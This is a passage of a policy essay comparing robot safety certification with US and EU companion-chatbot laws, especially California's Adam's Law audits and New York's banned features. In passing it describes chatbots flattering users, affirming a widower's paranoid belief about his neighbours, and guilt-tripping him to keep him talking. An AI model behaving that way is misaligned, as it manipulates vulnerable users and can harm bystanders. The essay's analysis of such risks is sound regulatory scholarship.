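Most published criticism of ISO 13482 is about people and situations it overlooks. In *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces*, Salvini and colleagues (2021) argue that the 2014 edition lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders because it implicitly assumes that a street presents the same hazards as a house or an office. They say public spaces are different because of crowds, social norms about how close to come, and people who misbehave. A robot could therefore hold a valid certificate and still be unsafe on a busy pavement.

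Chatbots can also harm bystanders. If the widower's chatbot agrees that the neighbours are spying on him, the neighbours may get hurt, though they never accepted any terms of service. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery made people less willing to repair a quarrel, which also harms the other person in the quarrel. A certificate that covered only harm to users would leave out both kinds of harm.

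Jae-Seong Lee's complaint in IEEE Spectrum about missing limits and tests rests on a broader argument that safety is a property of the relationship between person and robot, not of the machine alone. The robot's actions change what the person does, which changes what the robot perceives and does next. Lee thinks a maker can't avoid this problem by narrowing the conditions of use, because clutter, visitors and frail residents are normal in a home. Lee also asks whose gait and whose idea of acceptable risk set the baseline, and objects that older people are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard. Their lack of representation is the easiest of these problems to fix, because a committee can invite older people next month, while a test method for a relationship may take years to develop.

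North America has a separate standard, UL 3300, for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. Its title describes a companion robot that chats with a resident better than the title of ISO 13482 does. But UL 3300 is a product-safety standard, concerned mainly with fire, electric shock and injury. "Communication" refers to the robot's purpose, and the standard does not assess whether its conversation is good for users.

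*Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* finds that the Machinery Regulation also falls short of regulating robots comprehensively, but considers it sensible to begin with safety, as a basic human need. This is a fair defence of robot law, but it is less helpful for chatbots, where physical safety is hardly at issue and most of the problems are among those left for later.

### California: from disclosure to audits

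California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. The operator must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. These rules cover adults, so they would protect the widower if he lived in California.

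That list does not include outside assessment. An earlier version of SB 243, which CalMatters summarises, would have required regular third-party audits of every companion platform, but the final law does not.

Audits returned a year later, for children only, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026 (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits children must do a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. In the assessment, the operator must summarise the results of evaluations for each type of harm, cite the public benchmarks it consulted, and justify any decision to rely on public benchmarks alone. It must then take and document reasonable measures against the risks it found.

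Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that coverage depends on what a chatbot can do. It therefore probably extends to some general assistants as well as apps sold as companions. Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. A company that keeps children out has to do little more than check ages and describe how it does so.

Several of the default settings could have come from the hazard analysis of the widower's companion. For children, push notifications and memory of earlier conversations are off, sessions end after an hour, and total use is limited to two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to have emotions, discouraging breaks, flattering a child excessively or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. An inspector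 can check the defaults in minutes, but checking for excessive flattery would require the kind of grading on which clinicians and model judges still disagree.

The law is weaker than its drafts in important ways. The June version, as the Assembly committee described it, required operators to assess the likelihood of harm, differences between age groups, and data from actual use. The enacted version requires a summary of evaluation results. ISO defines risk as the combination of the likelihood of harm and its severity, so a company could comply without estimating risk. Another draft contained a general duty to ensure that a chatbot poses no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, but lawmakers removed that duty (CalMatters, 2026).

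Psychological harm counts only if it is severe and reasonably foreseeable in "a reasonable child". That test may exclude unusually vulnerable children, who most need protection. By contrast, ISO 13482 directs makers to consider differences in users' knowledge and physical condition.

The first audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before release for chatbots that appear later, and audits then repeat every two years. A substantial modification requires an extra audit beforehand only if the risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. The operator writes that assessment, so it partly decides when it needs an auditor. The auditor reports whether the operator has set up and followed policies that comply with the law, and describes how the operator tested its safeguards. There is no pass mark for the chatbot's behaviour. The full report is confidential once the attorney general has it, and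 the public gets only a high-level summary.

SB 1119 contains two versions of the audit section. One forbids the auditor any financial interest in the operator, forbids payment that depends on the result, and requires the lead auditor to sign under penalty of perjury. The other omits these rules and applies if another bill, AB 1405, becomes law and takes effect by 1 January 2027. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that the bill became law on 9 September, so the shorter version should apply. AB 1405 may partly make up for the omitted rules, because it creates a state registry of AI auditors with its own standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A companion bill, SB 813, sets out how third-party organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law.

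Until 2032, operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit. This exempts start-ups, but probably also most companies that sell only companionship. Even Character.AI, judging by the winning bid for its platform, was probably far below the threshold. A general assistant that sometimes acts as a companion will therefore be audited before many apps designed to foster attachment.

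### New York: a list of banned features

New York instead restricts chatbot features directly, without requiring a risk assessment, audit or certificate. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that operators may not provide to minors from 1 January 2027. They include outputs that suggest the chatbot is human or has feelings, claim a personal relationship with the user, offer personal opinions, flatter, or encourage secrecy. The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

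A list of bans is easier to read than a risk assessment, but it can demand zero failures, which robot standards mostly avoid. Robot makers have to show that a safety function fails rarely enough. New York's definition covers features that produce a banned output "at any point" in an interaction, which on a plain reading allows no failures. Suppose a chatbot sends a million replies a day to young New Yorkers and one in 100,000 is flattering. It would send ten banned replies a day, and if a court counted each as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $250,000 a day. By the formula for trials without a failure, a tester would need about 300,000 clean replies to support a claim that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000, and no number of clean replies could support a claim that it is zero.

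Two of the bans could also obstruct good care. One bars the chatbot from using information about a minor's health or wellbeing that it learned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. Read literally, this would stop it from connecting a hint about suicide on Monday with another on Tuesday. The other bars unprompted questions about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. If a teenager cheerfully mentions giving away a pet, asking whether something is wrong might break New York's rule, while failing to ask would count as a serious failure in VERA-MH. California avoided the memory problem by exempting information necessary for a child's safety. New York's attorney general has the power to make rules implementing the law and could start with this problem.

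In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, and asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A certifier would have to answer that question before testing a chatbot.

### The pattern across states

By the start of September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them. All twelve require operators to disclose that the user is talking to AI and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring people to help. Ten add stronger protections for minors. Several forbid chatbots to pose as licensed mental health professionals.

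The crisis protocol is the closest thing in these laws to a safety function, and a company usually must have one before it can offer the chatbot. But the laws, as Tobey and colleagues describe them, specify little about how well the protocol has to work. Hawaii requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, and Oregon requires clinical best practice when a user continues to express such thoughts after a referral, but neither requirement limits how many crises a detector may miss. A protocol could be lawful whether its detector misses one crisis in twenty or one in a thousand.

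Connecticut is stricter about minors and forbids offering them a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Few language models could pass this test if it were read literally, because someone can usually coax a model into almost anything. Nobody holds robots to this test. An arm strong enough to lift a resident is capable of hurting her, and the certifier asks how likely that is and what prevents it.

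Levy reports that Congress has done little to regulate AI and that President Trump has warned states against regulating it. The GUARD Act, which senators introduced in October 2025, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors.

### Europe, toys and medical devices

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that do this by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. A companion that makes the widower feel guilty for saying goodnight might qualify, though a prosecutor would have to show both distortion and significant harm. Forty pleasant evenings with the companion would be much harder to fit under the ban, because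 they involve no obvious manipulative or deceptive technique.

Under the Act's timetable, a separate duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious, was due to start on 2 August 2026. It helps people who mistake a chatbot for a person, which the widower has never done. Neither rule requires an outside body to examine an ordinary companion app.

When the same language model is built into a teddy bear, a different law applies. The EU's toy safety regulation, adopted in 2025, is one of the few product laws that explicitly treat children's mental health as part of the safety a manufacturer must ensure. It does not apply until 1 August 2030.

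In the United States, a chatbot becomes a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition. The FDA can then require evidence of safety and effectiveness before sale, which is more than any companion law requires. Its advisers met in November 2025 to discuss mental-health devices built on generative AI, including a hypothetical chatbot therapist for adults with depression. California's Adam's Law relies on this system by forbidding chatbots to attempt to diagnose or treat a child's mental health unless the FDA regulates them as devices for that purpose.

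This gives companies an awkward incentive to promise less. If a company claims its chatbot relieves depression, the FDA wants clinical evidence, but the company can avoid the FDA by selling the same software as a friend for lonely people, even if its users are just as depressed.

### What the auditor checks against

An independent auditor is only as useful as the criteria they apply. Four kinds of criteria are in use or forthcoming, and each is used to assess something different.

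| Yardstick | What the auditor asks | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Product standard, such as ISO 13482 | Does this design meet the requirements? | A robot whose maker set a poor limit and justified it well |
| Management system, ISO/IEC 42001 | Does the company manage its AI risks in an orderly way? | A detector that misses 5% of crises, if the company recorded and accepted the risk |
| Statute, such as Adam's Law | Does the operator have compliant policies, and follow them? | A chatbot that behaves badly despite reasonable measures |
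| Developer's own policy | Did the company do what it promised? | Anything the company never promised |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the standard that AI companies can already be certified against. It requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess its risks and its effects on people, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. Certification is useful evidence about a company, but it doesn't test the chatbot itself, so it doesn't show how the chatbot replies when a user hints at suicide.

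Robot certification differs less from chatbot auditing than the table suggests. ISO 13482 also leaves many limits to the maker, and the Machinery Regulation accepts approval of a quality system as one route to the CE mark. However, a robot assessor can usually go beyond the paperwork and test in a laboratory whether the arm stops. An auditor under Adam's Law has a right to see documents, but the operator may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The statute gives the auditor no right to run new tests. Adding a day of testing the live chatbot with a set of secret test characters would bring the audit much closer to robot certification.

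### The case for outside certification

Supporters of compulsory assessment mainly cite the scale of the danger. Newsom said when he signed the two audit bills that AI's "scale and potential consequences" require sustained action from every level of government, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). Jerry McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, wants more oversight as the public learns of the risks. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, calls Adam's Law necessary to keep children safe as chatbots spread.

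Commercial incentives provide a better argument for independent assessment, because a company that may profit from flattery can't be the only judge of its own restraint. The Assembly committee cites Cheng and colleagues, who concluded that flattery drives engagement as well as harm, so a company that removes it may lose users to one that doesn't. The committee also quotes a letter in which 42 state attorneys general told AI developers that sycophantic and delusional outputs are "dark patterns", meaning designs that undermine people's ability to choose.

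Parts of the industry have accepted some of this. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and the campaign group Common Sense Media proposed a California ballot measure on chatbots and children. They dropped it after other child-safety groups objected to its content and to bypassing the legislature, but SB 1119 built on its framework. Large companies can gain from audits because they can afford them and smaller rivals may not be able to, so their support is weak evidence that the rules are strict enough. Two of the bill's supporters, Children Now and Encode, wanted it to be stronger.

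### The case against

The American Innovators Network told the Assembly committee that SB 1119 would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups, and a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's duties overly prescriptive and burdensome. The revenue exemption addresses much of the complaint about audits by leaving out small companion apps, but a company's number of employees has little to do with how attached a user becomes. A cheaper assessment would be better than none. Almost any company can afford an open test such as VERA-MH, even if it can't afford a full audit.

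The Business Council of New York State's memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* argues that New York's bill would cover educational, research and general-purpose tools and effectively ban minors from using them. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* dates the memo to 9 May, before the bill's final text, and reports that Common Sense Media saw the measure as a victory for children and a model for other states.

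The objection still has some force under the enacted law, which exempts research and technical assistants only if they can't respond on other topics. Most general assistants therefore don't qualify. "Effectively ban" seems too strong, though, because a company can keep serving teenagers if it removes the listed features. The difficulty is doing so reliably with a model that might flatter someone once in 100,000 replies. Some companies may prefer to exclude minors, and a teenager who would have asked a chatbot for help could then have no other source of it.

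TechNet, a trade association, complained that SB 1119 overlapped with SB 243. Lawmakers removed some of the overlap by repealing SB 243's provisions for minors. Differences between states are harder to remove. A company can often follow the strictest rule everywhere, as robot makers do when they design for several markets, but this fails when one state restricts what another encourages. New York's limits on remembering and asking about a teenager's state of mind may turn out to be such a case. A shared technical standard would help because states could use the same test even if they disagreed about the pass mark.

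A certificate can make people trust a product more than the evidence justifies. In the best-known example, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland had assessed the company's quality system and visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, without inspecting the implants or the business records. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an assessor like TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the devices, although it had to act on signs that something was wrong. EU medical device law has since made unannounced audits compulsory.

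The scandal is a stronger argument against auditing paperwork than against auditing in general. An inspector who had cut open one implant or read the silicone invoices might have ended the fraud years earlier. The equivalent for a companion chatbot is to inspect its logs without warning and test the version users have that day. But even a good inspector could certify only what somebody knows how to measure. A seal on the widower's app might correctly certify that it handles explicit talk of suicide well, and his sister might take it to mean that using the app for an hour a night is good for him.
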